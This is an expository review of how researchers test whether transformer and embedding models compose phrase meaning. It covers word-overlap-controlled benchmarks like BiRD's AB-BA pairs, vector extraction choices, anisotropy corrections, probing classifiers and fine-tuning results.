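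They also warn that beating a bag-of-words model does not prove composition. An average of word vectors loses some information about the words, so another model may do better simply by preserving more of it. Keeping word overlap uniform doesn't guarantee that a test measures composition either. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) reports that in PAWS-QQP, a set of paraphrase questions with scrambled words, the distance between the swapped words gives a clue to the answer.

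For transformers, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, separated meaning from grammatical form. They started from 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author". One variant, "the author was saved by the lawyer", keeps the meaning but changes the form, and another, "the author saved the lawyer", keeps the form but reverses the roles. They compared the cosines between sentence vectors from BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon with people's similarity ratings.

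Unlike the human ratings, the cosines in all four models reflected grammatical form rather than who did what to whom. The comparison slightly favours the reversed sentence because the passive adds "was" and "by", but Denning and colleagues also found little information about roles in any subset of the vectors' entries. Some attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer) captured the roles reliably, whatever the grammatical form. So the models do compute who did what to whom, but this has little influence on the sentence's vector.

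### When overlap points the wrong way

Fodor and colleagues went beyond holding word overlap constant and built a dataset, STS3k, in which overlap is a misleading clue in 1,735 of the 2,800 sentence pairs. Each pair has about 20 human ratings. More than half of the 1,735 are swaps, in which words exchange roles, such as "The firm paid for the project with the new government" and "the new government projected increased pay for the firm". Most of the others add details to one sentence, which lowers the overlap but leaves the main event unchanged. For example, a plane crash in the desert becomes a cargo plane crash in the rocky desert at night.

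They compared embedding models with a method based on semantic parsing, which labels the parts of a sentence by their role in the event. Their method, VerbNet-CN, averages fixed word vectors within each role, compares agent with agent and verb with verb, and combines the results with set weights. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings for the ordinary pairs and for the 1,735 misleading ones:

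| Method | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| SentBERT | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.652 | 0.647 |

The value in the first row is negative because averaging rates swaps as nearly identical and sentences with added details as less similar, while people do roughly the reverse. A narrower range of ratings can't explain it, since that can bring a correlation closer to zero but can't change its sign. The three transformers have this problem to a much lesser degree, especially DefSent, which was trained on dictionary definitions.

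VerbNet-CN's advantage should be discounted somewhat because the researchers corrected the parser's mistakes by hand and all the sentences have a single clause, which suits a method with a short list of roles. On ordinary pairs it is clearly worse than the transformers. Still, its result shows that fixed word vectors are good enough for this task if something else keeps track of the roles. Further training helped SentBERT mainly when the training data included the same kinds of pairs as the test. Its correlation on held-out pairs rose to between 0.8 and 0.85 after training on a random selection from the whole dataset, but only to 0.4 on the misleading pairs after training on the ordinary ones.

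Newer embedding models still have this weakness. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor with many of the same words but a different meaning. A model succeeds if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding and KaLM, were almost perfect when the distractor differed in a name or other entity. On a harder set, they did best when the main object of a description changed and did poorly when only a property (such as colour) or a relation (such as who acts on whom) changed. The text-generating models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made such errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers.

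Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, offer an explanation based on the sum of word vectors. Developers usually train embedding models for search, where a text's vector should be close to those of other texts on the same subject. If the vector for a combination has to stay close to the vectors of both its parts, its best direction is that of their sum, which is the same in either order. This argument is about ideal vectors, and a real model's vectors could differ from the sum just enough to record who bit whom in "the dog bit the man".

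Ralev and colleagues trained four embedding models to separate sentences from near-copies with a negation, swapped roles or a reversed spatial relation. Search quality on other data fell by 8 to 9% in three small models and by 40% in a larger one, and the models still didn't clearly separate sentences with swapped roles from the originals. Total training time was fixed, so part of the drop may come from less training on ordinary search examples.

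Asking a model directly can give very different results from comparing its vectors. In *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki collected human ratings for 918 sentence pairs with largely the same words. Averaged word vectors had a correlation of 0.437 with these ratings, the vectors of five transformers averaged 0.639, and VerbNet-CN reached 0.698. GPT-4, when asked to rate the same pairs, reached 0.838. It was not one of the five transformers, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. Still, a low score for sentence vectors is poor evidence that a large language model can't understand the sentences. Shared wording also makes direct questions harder. In *FrameBench* (2026), language models had more trouble choosing the correct sentence from a pair when the two were built to look alike, although the effect was weaker in Japanese than in English.

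## Getting a phrase vector out of a transformer

A transformer has no fixed place for the meaning of a phrase, so a tester has to choose which tokens and layer to take the vector from, and what form of input to use.

### Which tokens

BERT puts the CLS token before its input and another special token, SEP, after it. "Law school" therefore becomes four tokens: CLS, "law", "school" and SEP. Yu and Ettinger tested five ways of getting a phrase vector from such a sequence:

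- **CLS**: the vector at the CLS token.
- **Head-Word**: the vector of the phrase's last word. A model might gather the meaning of a phrase at its central word, or head. The datasets don't mark heads, so the last word serves as a stand-in.
- **Avg-Phrase**: the average of the vectors of the phrase's own tokens.
- **Avg-All**: the average over all tokens in the input, including the special ones.
- **SEP**: the vector at the SEP token.

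If the phrase runs from token a to token b, and eₓ is the vector of token x in the chosen layer, Avg-Phrase is

v = (1 / (b − a + 1)) · Σ eₓ, summed over x from a to b.

The average of the token vectors for "law school" is half the sum of two vectors. Unlike a sum of fixed word vectors, this average can differ from the one for "school law", because attention has mixed information between the tokens. At the input to the first layer, however, both phrases contain the same two word vectors and the same two position vectors, so their averages are nearly identical.

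In a PhD dissertation that extends this work, Yu (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Compositionality in Neural Language Models*, lists several alternatives, such as joining the vectors of the first and last tokens end to end, or taking the largest value in each dimension. Yu left them out because it is harder to trace how the words contribute to the result. Joining vectors has another drawback for AB-BA pairs. If a and b are fixed word vectors of length 1 with cosine c, then

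cos([a; b], [b; a]) = (a · b + b · a) / 2 = c.

The cosine for "law school / school law" would then just be the cosine between "law" and "school". Head-Word has a similar problem, since it compares "school" in one phrase with "law" in the other.

### Which layer

Yu and Ettinger tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT), XLNet (which learns to predict tokens in varying orders) and XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual version of RoBERTa). They first gave each model the phrases alone and correlated the cosines with human ratings for all of BiRD.

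Avg-Phrase and Avg-All had the highest correlations in every model. These correlations peaked at layer 1 in every model except DistilBERT, then stayed fairly steady in BERT and fell quickly in RoBERTa and XLNet. Head-Word and SEP did worse, but still clearly better than chance.

The CLS token starts with the same vector for every phrase, so at first it contains no information about the phrase. Its correlation rose rapidly through the early layers as attention brought in information from the words. It then peaked in the middle layers and declined, except in DistilBERT, where it kept rising through the last layer.

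The table shows the highest correlation Yu reports for each model across all layers and vector types, and the layers Yu and Ettinger recommend for Avg-Phrase.

| Model | Highest correlation on all of BiRD | Recommended layers for a phrase alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.565 | Middle |
| RoBERTa | 0.562 | Early |
| DistilBERT | 0.606 | Late |
| XLNet | 0.568 | Early |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.471 | Early |

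Adding fixed fastText vectors gave 0.601 on the same data. Only DistilBERT scored higher, and only slightly, even though each figure in the table is the best of dozens of combinations.

For representing word content, Yu and Ettinger recommend the middle layers of all five models when the phrase is inside a sentence, and they advise against using CLS as a phrase vector, except in DistilBERT's final layer. They found only weak signs of composition, mostly in late layers. These appeared in DistilBERT's CLS token, RoBERTa's Avg-Phrase, and XLM-RoBERTa's Avg-Phrase when the phrase was in a sentence.

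Many people use the last layer by default, which is a poor choice for short phrases. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2022) compared the similarity of averaged BERT vectors with human ratings for 25,736 phrase pairs from PPDB. For the shortest pairs, averaging at most 2.5 words per phrase, the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the ratings, compared with 0.35 for averaged fixed word vectors. For pairs averaging four to six words, BERT did better than the fixed vectors, with 0.51 compared with 0.41. On short phrases, BERT's earlier layers did substantially better than its last one.

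### Alone or inside a sentence

A two-word input is unusual for a model trained on longer text, so Yu and Ettinger also tested phrases inside sentences from Wikipedia. For each pair, they looked for a sentence containing the first phrase, then replaced that phrase with the second. For example, "she applied to law school" would become "she applied to school law".

Both phrases are put in the same sentence because a word's vector depends on its position as well as its meaning. Burdick and colleagues found that the vectors for "action" in "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation" had a cosine of just 0.28, although the phrases are paraphrases. If the phrases are in different sentences, a low cosine could come from such shifts in position. The drawback of using one sentence is that the second phrase often fits badly. Yu and Ettinger accepted this, and thought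 a bad fit might even help a model distinguish the phrases.

When the phrases were placed in sentences, Avg-Phrase was consistently the best vector on the full dataset, and its correlation fell much less in later layers. The surrounding words interfere more with the other vectors. In a 20-token sentence, for instance, Avg-All averages 18 tokens that are the same for both phrases, so its cosine will be high almost regardless of what the phrases mean.

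Burdick and colleagues measured how much a phrase's vector depends on the sentence around it, using several thousand paraphrases from PPDB and about 80 sentences per phrase. The vectors of the same phrase in different sentences had an average cosine of 0.82. The cosine between a phrase's vector in isolation and the average of its vectors in sentences was 0.74. They concluded that BERT represents isolated phrases much as it represents phrases in context, and used isolated phrases from then on.

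Averaging many vectors removes much of the variation between sentences, so the figures are less reassuring than they look. If the vectors have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.82 with each other, their average has a length of about √0.82 = 0.91. The isolated phrase has a cosine of 0.74 with that average, so its cosine with a single in-sentence vector is about 0.74 × 0.91 = 0.67. Removing the sentence therefore changes the vector considerably more than replacing it with another sentence. The study also chose pairs in which at least one phrase had six or more tokens, and two-word phrases may well depend more on context.

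### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

A cosine of 0.82 between two phrases is hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated phrases. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo, produce anisotropic vectors, which are not spread evenly across all directions, in every layer that takes context into account. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens, which would be about 0 if the vectors were evenly spread.

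A few of the vector's entries, or dimensions, account for most of the cosine similarity between random tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine of two vectors u and v into a sum of one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|). In layer 11 of BERT, random tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, and one dimension out of 768 accounted for 88% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and one dimension accounted for over 99% of it.

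For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1. Adding a third entry of 10 to each vector raises these cosines to 100/101 ≈ 0.99 and 99/101 ≈ 0.98. With this entry added, any two two-dimensional vectors of length 1 have a cosine between 0.98 and 1.

If the large entry is the same for every token, as in this example, it doesn't affect the correlation with human ratings. But outlier dimensions also vary a lot between tokens, so they can determine which pairs get higher cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The outlier dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Removing them from GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions.

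The simplest remedy is to compare each result with the same measurement on random pairs, as Liu and Neubig did for their reconstruction errors. This shows how much of a cosine is due to anisotropy, but it doesn't stop an outlier dimension from determining which pairs score higher. Standardising the dimensions does. For each dimension, the tester computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over many tokens, and replaces each value x with

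z = (x − μ) / σ.

Timkey and van Schijndel also tried subtracting only the mean, removing the directions in which the vectors vary most, and comparing the ranks of the entries instead of their values. Standardising worked best, and improved agreement with human ratings of word pairs in nearly all layers. The last layers then did about as well as the middle ones. Cosine may therefore account for some of the decline that Yu and Ettinger saw in later layers of RoBERTa and XLNet, but probably not all of it, because their paraphrase classifier, which doesn't use cosine, also became less accurate in those layers.

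Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, offers a quick check for anisotropy, which is to measure the share of total variance in the single most variable dimension. The share was above 1% in nine of 19 models tested on sentence pairs, and in those nine a rank-based similarity measure beat cosine by 0.053 in correlation with human labels. In the other ten, no alternative to cosine gave a useful improvement. Removing the ten strongest directions raised cosine's average correlation from 0.32 to 0.42 in the more anisotropic group but slightly lowered it in the other, so it's worth checking for anisotropy before correcting for it. Recent large models also differ greatly in anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports about 60 times as much in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic of six models.

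### Cosine or a trained probe

Even after these corrections, cosine similarity can miss information that a trained probe would find. Testers leave the model unchanged while training the probe because, as *Lost in State Space* (2026) explains, the aim is to measure what the vectors already contain, and training the model further would obscure this.

In Yu's dissertation, the two methods gave different results for recurrent neural network grammars, an older type of model that builds up phrases according to their grammatical structure. Cosine similarities between their phrase vectors had a correlation of at most 0.283 with BiRD's ratings, about half of BERT's. But a probe trained on the same kind of vectors distinguished paraphrases from random phrases 82.5% of the time. Yu suggests that cosine may miss information that the probe can use, but also that a yes-or-no question may be easier than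 matching fine-grained ratings.

The main risk is that the probe learns the task itself. Yu and Ettinger deliberately used a simple classifier with one hidden layer of 256 units. But its input is two concatenated BERT vectors, 1,536 numbers in total, so the first layer alone has about 393,000 weights, while the uncontrolled task provided fewer than 10,000 training pairs. A probe of this size could learn from those pairs which words tend to be interchangeable, even if the model's vectors encoded only which words were present.

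One safeguard is to keep the words or word combinations in the test out of the training data. Another is to train the same probe on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has combined information from different words. Any accuracy the probe reaches on these vectors must come from the words, their positions and what the probe itself has learned. Liu and Neubig also compared how well probes did with little training data, since a probe that needs few examples has less opportunity to learn the task.

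A bigger probe doesn't always score higher. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) trained probes to detect properties of long passages, using 1,400 examples for each property. For five of the properties, including hedging and causation, a two-layer probe did worse than a linear one because it overfitted, learning accidental features of the training examples.

Cosine is more practical than a probe for testing BiRD's AB-BA pairs, because there are only 410 of them. It's also the right choice when users will compare the model's vectors by cosine. A probe is more useful when there are thousands of labelled examples and the goal is to find out whether the vectors contain the information at all.

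### Phrases whose meaning depends on the sentence

BiRD's raters saw phrases without any context, so their ratings can't show whether a model uses the surrounding sentence correctly. Pham, Yoon and colleagues (2022) built the Phrase-in-Context benchmark (PiC) to test this. They searched Wikipedia for noun phrases that might have different meanings on two pages, such as "massive figure", which can mean a large number or a huge shape. Language experts then rephrased each phrase to fit each page, using different words where possible. The benchmark has three main tasks.

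The first task is to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing in a given sentence, where chance accuracy is 50%. For six BERT-type models, cosines between Avg-Phrase vectors gave an average accuracy of 50.8% without the sentence and 63.4% with it. Trained classifiers reached 66.7% with the sentence but 35.4% without it, far below chance. The likely reason is that the same two phrases can match in one sentence and not in another. A classifier that memorises a pair's label in training gives the wrong answer when the pair appears in the test set with the other sentence.

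Another task is to find the phrase that best matches a query phrase in a passage of 11 sentences. Students found the exact phrase 73.6% of the time, trained experts 90.5%, and the four best participants 95%. Ranking candidates by the cosine similarity of their BERT Avg-Phrase vectors to the query's found the right phrase 29.8% of the time when BERT received each phrase alone and 47.4% when it also received the surrounding sentence. Most models that other researchers had trained further, for example on sentence similarity, improved little or did worse when given the sentence. When Pham and colleagues trained models to mark the start and end of the phrase in the passage, accuracy rose to about 93 or 94%.

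The last task shows that this high score doesn't require much understanding of context. The document now contains the same phrase twice, with different meanings, and only one occurrence matches the query. The trained models found one of the two occurrences 94% of the time but the correct one only 55% of the time, little better than guessing between them. Further training on this task raised the average to 64%. Pham and colleagues estimate the best human performance at about 95%, based on the previous task.

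### Decoder-only and embedding models

Most large language models today are decoder-only, like GPT-2, so their tokens can't attend to later ones. In "law school", only the vector at "school" can reflect the whole phrase. These models usually have no CLS token, so Liu and Neubig used the vector at the last token for GPT-2 instead. When a phrase is inside a sentence, the vector at its last token can reflect the words before it but not those after it.

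Despite this, most comparisons do not favour the last token over an average. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared four methods on words and short multi-word expressions in eight models, and averaging the item's own tokens gave the most consistent results. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports similar patterns for sentences with both methods, but a weaker signal from the last token. Agarwal found a small advantage for averaging on passages of mostly 300 to 500 tokens, while *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports little difference.

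None of these studies held word overlap constant. An average may do well, as Avg-Phrase did on the full BiRD dataset, because it preserves more word content. The results therefore don't show which vector is better for detecting composition, so it makes sense to test both.

Averaging also causes a problem when the phrase is the whole input. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors of tokens in the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other. The first word of an isolated phrase therefore contributes almost the same direction to the average, whatever the word is. Putting neutral text before the phrase avoids this.

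Embedding models remove most of these choices, because the developer has already decided how to combine the token vectors into one. If a model is available only through an online service, the tester usually can't get a separate vector for a phrase inside a sentence. For this reason, Pham and colleagues could test Google's Universal Sentence Encoder only on isolated phrases. Embedding the whole sentence is a poor substitute, because the rest of the sentence also affects the vector.

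Cosine is usually safe for embedding models, because their training tends to spread the vectors out. Parupudi found an exception in E5-Mistral, so the variance check is still useful. A bad result is also easier to interpret than for BERT. It means that the single vector people actually use doesn't capture the phrase's meaning well, though that meaning might still be found elsewhere in the model.

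## What BERT and four similar models scored

Yu and Ettinger tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa. The cosines between phrase vectors agreed fairly well with human ratings across all of BiRD, but most of this agreement disappeared on the 410 AB-BA pairs, where both phrases contain the same words.

The table gives each model's highest correlation, as listed in Yu's dissertation, with only the phrase as input. The last column is an estimate of what each model would have scored on AB-BA pairs if the narrower spread of their ratings were the only difference.

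| Model | All of BiRD | AB-BA pairs | Expected on AB-BA pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.565 | 0.201 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.222 | 0.38 |
| DistilBERT | 0.606 | 0.228 | 0.42 |
| XLNet | 0.568 | 0.070 | 0.39 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.471 | 0.044 | 0.31 |

By this estimate, the narrower ratings explain about half of the fall for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and a little over a third for XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa. The obvious explanation for the rest is that the models rely on word content.

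The AB-BA figures also overstate how well the models typically did, because each is the best result from all layers and all five kinds of phrase vector. Many of the other vectors had correlations near zero. Avg-Phrase and Avg-All did best on the full dataset but had no lead on the AB-BA pairs.

Luck alone can't explain the correlations of about 0.2. If a model had 60 unrelated phrase vectors with no real connection to the ratings, the best of them would typically reach about 0.12 on 410 pairs. Vectors from the same model resemble each other, which lowers that figure. So the phrase vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT do seem to reflect something about word order that matters to people, but it accounts for only 4 or 5% of the variance in the ratings. Some of the correlation may not come from composition. A weighted sum of word vectors also gives higher cosines to AB-BA pairs whose two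 words are alike, and Yu and Ettinger didn't report how well such a sum correlates with the ratings on these pairs.

### Where some agreement remained

With bare phrases, the CLS token did comparatively well in the later layers of RoBERTa and DistilBERT, as did RoBERTa's Avg-Phrase. DistilBERT's CLS token is the most promising because its correlation on the full dataset also keeps rising through the last layer. Yu and Ettinger suggest that this token may hold something like the meaning of the whole input. RoBERTa's CLS result is more surprising because pre-training gave that token no task of its own.

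Yu also subtracted each vector's AB-BA correlation from its correlation on the full dataset, and took a large difference as a sign of reliance on word content. By this measure, CLS and SEP rely less on word content than the averaged vectors do, and later layers less than early ones. The difference is a poor measure on its own, because a vector with no information about the phrase would score zero on both datasets and show no difference. RoBERTa's later layers have this problem to a lesser degree, since their correlations fall less but were already fairly low on the full dataset.

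Placing the phrases in Wikipedia sentences raised the AB-BA correlations overall, but the highest was still below 0.3. It came from Avg-Phrase in the final layers of XLM-RoBERTa, where the correlation was zero without a sentence. XLM-RoBERTa's best correlation for bare phrases on the full dataset was 0.471, and the narrower range of ratings among AB-BA pairs should lower that to about 0.31. The narrower range could therefore explain most of the drop in this one case, but this is the best result from more than 500 combinations of model, layer, vector and input.

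The sentence may also have raised the correlation for a reason that has little to do with phrase meaning. The second phrase of each pair went into a sentence written for the first, so its vector may partly reflect how badly it fits there. If phrases that differ more in meaning also tend to fit worse, the correlation would rise even if the model did not represent what "school law" means.

### A trained classifier instead of cosine

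The paraphrase classifier joins the phrase vectors u and v end to end and computes

h = ReLU(W₁[u; v] + b₁)

p = softmax(W₂h + b₂).

The hidden layer h has 256 numbers, and ReLU replaces negative ones with zero. Softmax turns the two final scores into probabilities for "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase". Training adjusts only the weights (W₁ and W₂) and the constants (b₁ and b₂). Yu and Ettinger trained a separate classifier for every layer and kind of vector, and kept a quarter of the pairs for testing. They used a fairly simple classifier to see how easily one can extract the information from the vectors.

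These are the highest accuracies for bare phrases, in percent, where guessing gives 50:

| Model | Uncontrolled pairs | Pairs with 50% word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.1 | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa | 94.6 | 60.1 |
| DistilBERT | 95.3 | 63.5 |
| XLNet | 94.2 | 63.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 92.8 | 58.3 |

The figures come from Yu's dissertation. The controlled accuracies are somewhat higher there than in the 2020 paper, where Yu and Ettinger describe them as only slightly above 50%, with a very slight rise towards the middle layers in some cases. With sentence context, the paper gives the highest accuracy as around 60%.

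An accuracy of 64% is clearly above chance, since chance would change the result by only about two percentage points in a test of some 2,900 pairs. But it isn't evidence of composition, because a classifier could reach 64% by comparing only the words that differ in each pair. It's surprising that the classifiers didn't do better, given that they could use this method. The controlled version also has harder non-paraphrases, which partly explain the drop of about 30 points.

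### Kintsch's landmark test

The models did well on an older test of composition, which the psychologist Walter Kintsch introduced in 2001. It uses verbs with several senses. For example, "ran" means something close to "gallop" in "the horse ran" and something close to "dissolve" in "the color ran". "Gallop" and "dissolve" serve as landmarks. A model passes if its vector for "horse ran" is closer to "gallop" and its vector for "color ran" is closer to "dissolve".

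Yu and Ettinger gave the models each phrase and landmark separately, without a surrounding sentence, and compared their vectors by cosine similarity. Avg-Phrase and Avg-All again did comparatively well in all the models. RoBERTa and XLNet were stronger in their early layers, while BERT and DistilBERT were more consistent across layers.

However, a model can pass this test by adding fixed word vectors. Suppose that all the word vectors have length 1 and these (invented) cosines with the landmarks:

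| Word | "gallop" | "dissolve" |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| color | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ran | 0.4 | 0.2 |

We can find which landmark is closer to a sum of two vectors by adding the two vectors' cosines with each landmark and comparing the totals. For "horse ran", the totals are 0.9 for "gallop" and 0.3 for "dissolve". For "color ran", they are 0.5 and 0.6. Both answers are right, because horses have more to do with galloping and colors with dissolving. The sum would give the same answers for "ran horse" and "ran color".

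The Head-Word results are a little more informative. The last word in these phrases is the verb, and a fixed vector for "ran" would be closer to the same landmark both times, so it would get exactly one of the two phrases right. BERT and DistilBERT did well with this token, so the verb's vector must have contained information about the subject. That could reflect a real shift in the sense of "ran", but a trace of "horse" in the vector might be enough to produce the same result.

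Yu and Ettinger discount the good scores for two reasons. The pattern across models and layers resembled the results of the uncontrolled tests, which suggests that word content was responsible. Kintsch's material also has only four sets of items, too few to filter for such effects. The four sets contain eight phrases, so each phrase is worth 12.5 percentage points. Random guessing would get at least seven of the eight right about 3.5% of the time, so about two of the 60 combinations of layer and vector in a model like BERT should do so by chance.

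Yu added a second test from Kintsch, in which the CLS vector for a sentence should be closer to a reasonable inference than to an unreasonable one. For example, "the student washed the table" should be closer to "the table was clean" than to "the student was clean". BERT did best in the lower layers and XLNet in the deeper ones. The pattern again resembled that of the uncontrolled tests, and Yu suspects that the models benefited from a clue in the wording, perhaps a link between the subjects of the sentences.

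### Objections to the negative result

Cosine may be the wrong way to compare phrase vectors. Yu and Ettinger reply that the classifier doesn't use cosine and also did badly when word overlap was held constant. This reply is reasonable but indirect, because the classifier was given different phrases under a weaker control. Yu is more cautious in the dissertation than in the paper, and accepts that the vectors may contain information about composed meaning that simple methods can't extract.

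A more specific worry about cosine is that outlier dimensions may distort it. Yu and Ettinger describe no correction for them, and their study came out a year before Timkey and van Schijndel showed how much one dimension can dominate the cosines in BERT and XLNet. Standardising the dimensions could matter a good deal for AB-BA pairs, whose two vectors may differ only slightly. Testing this would require only the existing models and 410 pairs.

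Another objection is that two-word inputs are unnatural for models that learned from longer text. Sentence context helped on the AB-BA pairs, especially for XLM-RoBERTa, but not enough to change the overall result. *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (2023) found a larger effect of context when it tested how well BERT matches human judgements of which word dominates the meaning of a compound. BERT beat fixed word vectors only when it had context, and its correlation with the judgements was then close to 0.6. Poor results on bare phrases are therefore weak evidence about what BERT does with phrases in ordinary text.

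The most serious objection is that a model may use the meaning of a phrase without storing it in one vector. BERT could keep "law" and "school" largely separate and combine them only when it predicts a missing word. If it filled the gap in "after three years of law school, she became a ___" with "lawyer", and changed its prediction appropriately when the phrase was "school law", it would have used the combination of the words. Yu and Ettinger tested only vectors, so their study can't rule this out. This possibility is more plausible because Denning and colleagues found that some attention heads track who did what to whom, even though sentence vectors mostly don't.

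The information might also be spread over several tokens. Yu came close to testing this by giving a classifier all five kinds of vector at once, then estimating how much each contributed to its decisions. In BERT, Avg-Phrase and Head-Word had the most weight in most layers, and the CLS token's share peaked at layer 10. But these weights are for the uncontrolled pairs, where word content is enough for a high score, so they indicate where BERT stores information about words but give little evidence of where it might combine them.

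Yu also ran the tests on recurrent neural network grammars, older models that build up phrases according to grammatical structure, to check whether the transformers did poorly because their design has no fixed place for phrases. The grammars did no better. Their highest AB-BA correlation was −0.03, and their highest accuracy on the controlled paraphrases was 59.8%. On the task from Ettinger and colleagues of deciding whether a noun is the agent of a verb, the vectors built along the grammatical structure gave 51% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Vectors from a part of the model that read the words in order gave 60%. These grammars learned from far less text than BERT, so a larger model with the same design might do better, but a built-in place for phrases is not sufficient for good scores on these tests.

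### Later models

*Towards Equipping Transformer with the Ability of Systematic Compositionality* includes a rerun of the AB-BA test on ChatGPT in 2023. The researchers asked it to rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the phrases in each pair were in meaning. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.457 on all of BiRD and 0.233 on the AB-BA pairs. For instance, it rated "water body / body water" 0.7, while people rated it 0.381.

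Much of this fall is expected, because the ratings of AB-BA pairs cover a narrower range. A model with a correlation of 0.457 on the full dataset should reach only about 0.30 on these pairs. With 410 pairs, the margin of error around ChatGPT's 0.233 runs from about 0.14 to 0.32, so the result is compatible with ChatGPT handling AB-BA pairs as well as any others. The researchers, however, describe the fall as a plunge and conclude that ChatGPT aligns poorly with human judgement.

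The low score on the full dataset is odder, since adding fastText vectors gives 0.601. The method probably explains it. The researchers submitted 20 pairs at a time because they used a free browser extension with a daily limit. They also asked about similarity, although BiRD's raters had judged relatedness. *Traffic Light or Light Traffic?* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.719 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, probably a version of the same model, when it was asked for the relatedness of one pair at a time. GPT-4-Turbo reached 0.761 when the prompt included four examples.

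Meng and colleagues didn't report a separate score for the AB-BA pairs, so word overlap may have contributed to these correlations. Their other results suggest that overlap doesn't fully explain them. On Turney's multiple-choice questions, where many of the wrong options are related to the phrase's separate words, both models chose the right answer about 87% of the time. BERT's vectors scored 42.5%, and Turney's own method of adding word vectors had reached 50.1%. However, the questions come from WordNet, so the models may have learned many of the phrases as dictionary entries.

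When Meng and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning, it sometimes described the phrases correctly but gave an answer that didn't fit the description. For example, it described an "access road" as a road leading to a main road or destination and "road access" as the ability to reach or use a road, then rated their relatedness at 95 out of 100. The human score was 0.684, though BiRD's scores are relative, so the two scales aren't directly comparable. The researchers also examined 50 wrong answers to Turney's questions and found that the model had explained the terms correctly in 27 of them. Asking for explanations usually lowered the scores.

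Numerical ratings have a further weakness that would matter on AB-BA pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a rating of 65 to 1,725 pairs, more than half of the dataset. A model that gives most pairs the same number can still separate close phrases from unrelated ones, but it can't rank pairs whose human ratings differ only slightly. It might work better to have the model pick the pair closest in meaning from several, as BiRD's raters did.

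The ChatGPT result appears to be the only published AB-BA correlation for a large language model as of December 2026, and there seems to be none for current embedding models. GPT-4-Turbo would need a correlation of about 0.58 on AB-BA pairs to do as well on them as on the rest of BiRD. That is more than twice the highest correlation any of the five older models reached on them with bare phrases.

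## Whether further training repairs the weakness

Pre-training gives a model no target for the meaning of a phrase, so further training on a task that depends on phrase meaning might improve its phrase vectors. Yu and Ettinger tried this in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* by fine-tuning the same five models, that is, training them further on a smaller dataset made for one task. They then repeated the tests in which the two phrases share all or half of their words.

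One task was to recognise paraphrases among sentences with nearly the same words. Zhang, Baldridge and He introduced the dataset for it in *PAWS* (2019). A program swapped words of the same type within a real sentence, so that "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?". Raters corrected or rejected clumsy results, and five people judged whether each pair meant the same thing. Yu and Ettinger used PAWS-QQP, the part made from Quora questions, which has 11,988 training pairs and 677 evaluation pairs.

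Knowing which words a sentence contains helps little on PAWS pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary pairs of Quora questions, where sentences with the same words are usually paraphrases. It scored 90.5% on other ordinary pairs but 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS-QQP score to 85.0%, but raised a bag-of-words model's score only from 29.0% to 30.0%.

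The other task used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 215,154 phrases of various lengths. People had labelled how positive or negative each phrase is, and the models learned to predict the label on a five-level scale. This can require composition, since "not" reverses the sentiment of only some of the words that follow it.

### Scores after fine-tuning

The table gives each model's highest correlation with human ratings on the AB-BA pairs when the input is bare phrases, as listed in Yu's dissertation. The last column estimates what the model would score after sentiment training if it did as well on these pairs as on the rest of BiRD.

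| Model | Before | After PAWS | After sentiment | Expected after sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.222 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.38 |
| DistilBERT | 0.228 | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.41 |
| XLNet | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.196 | 0.44 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.228 | 0.36 |

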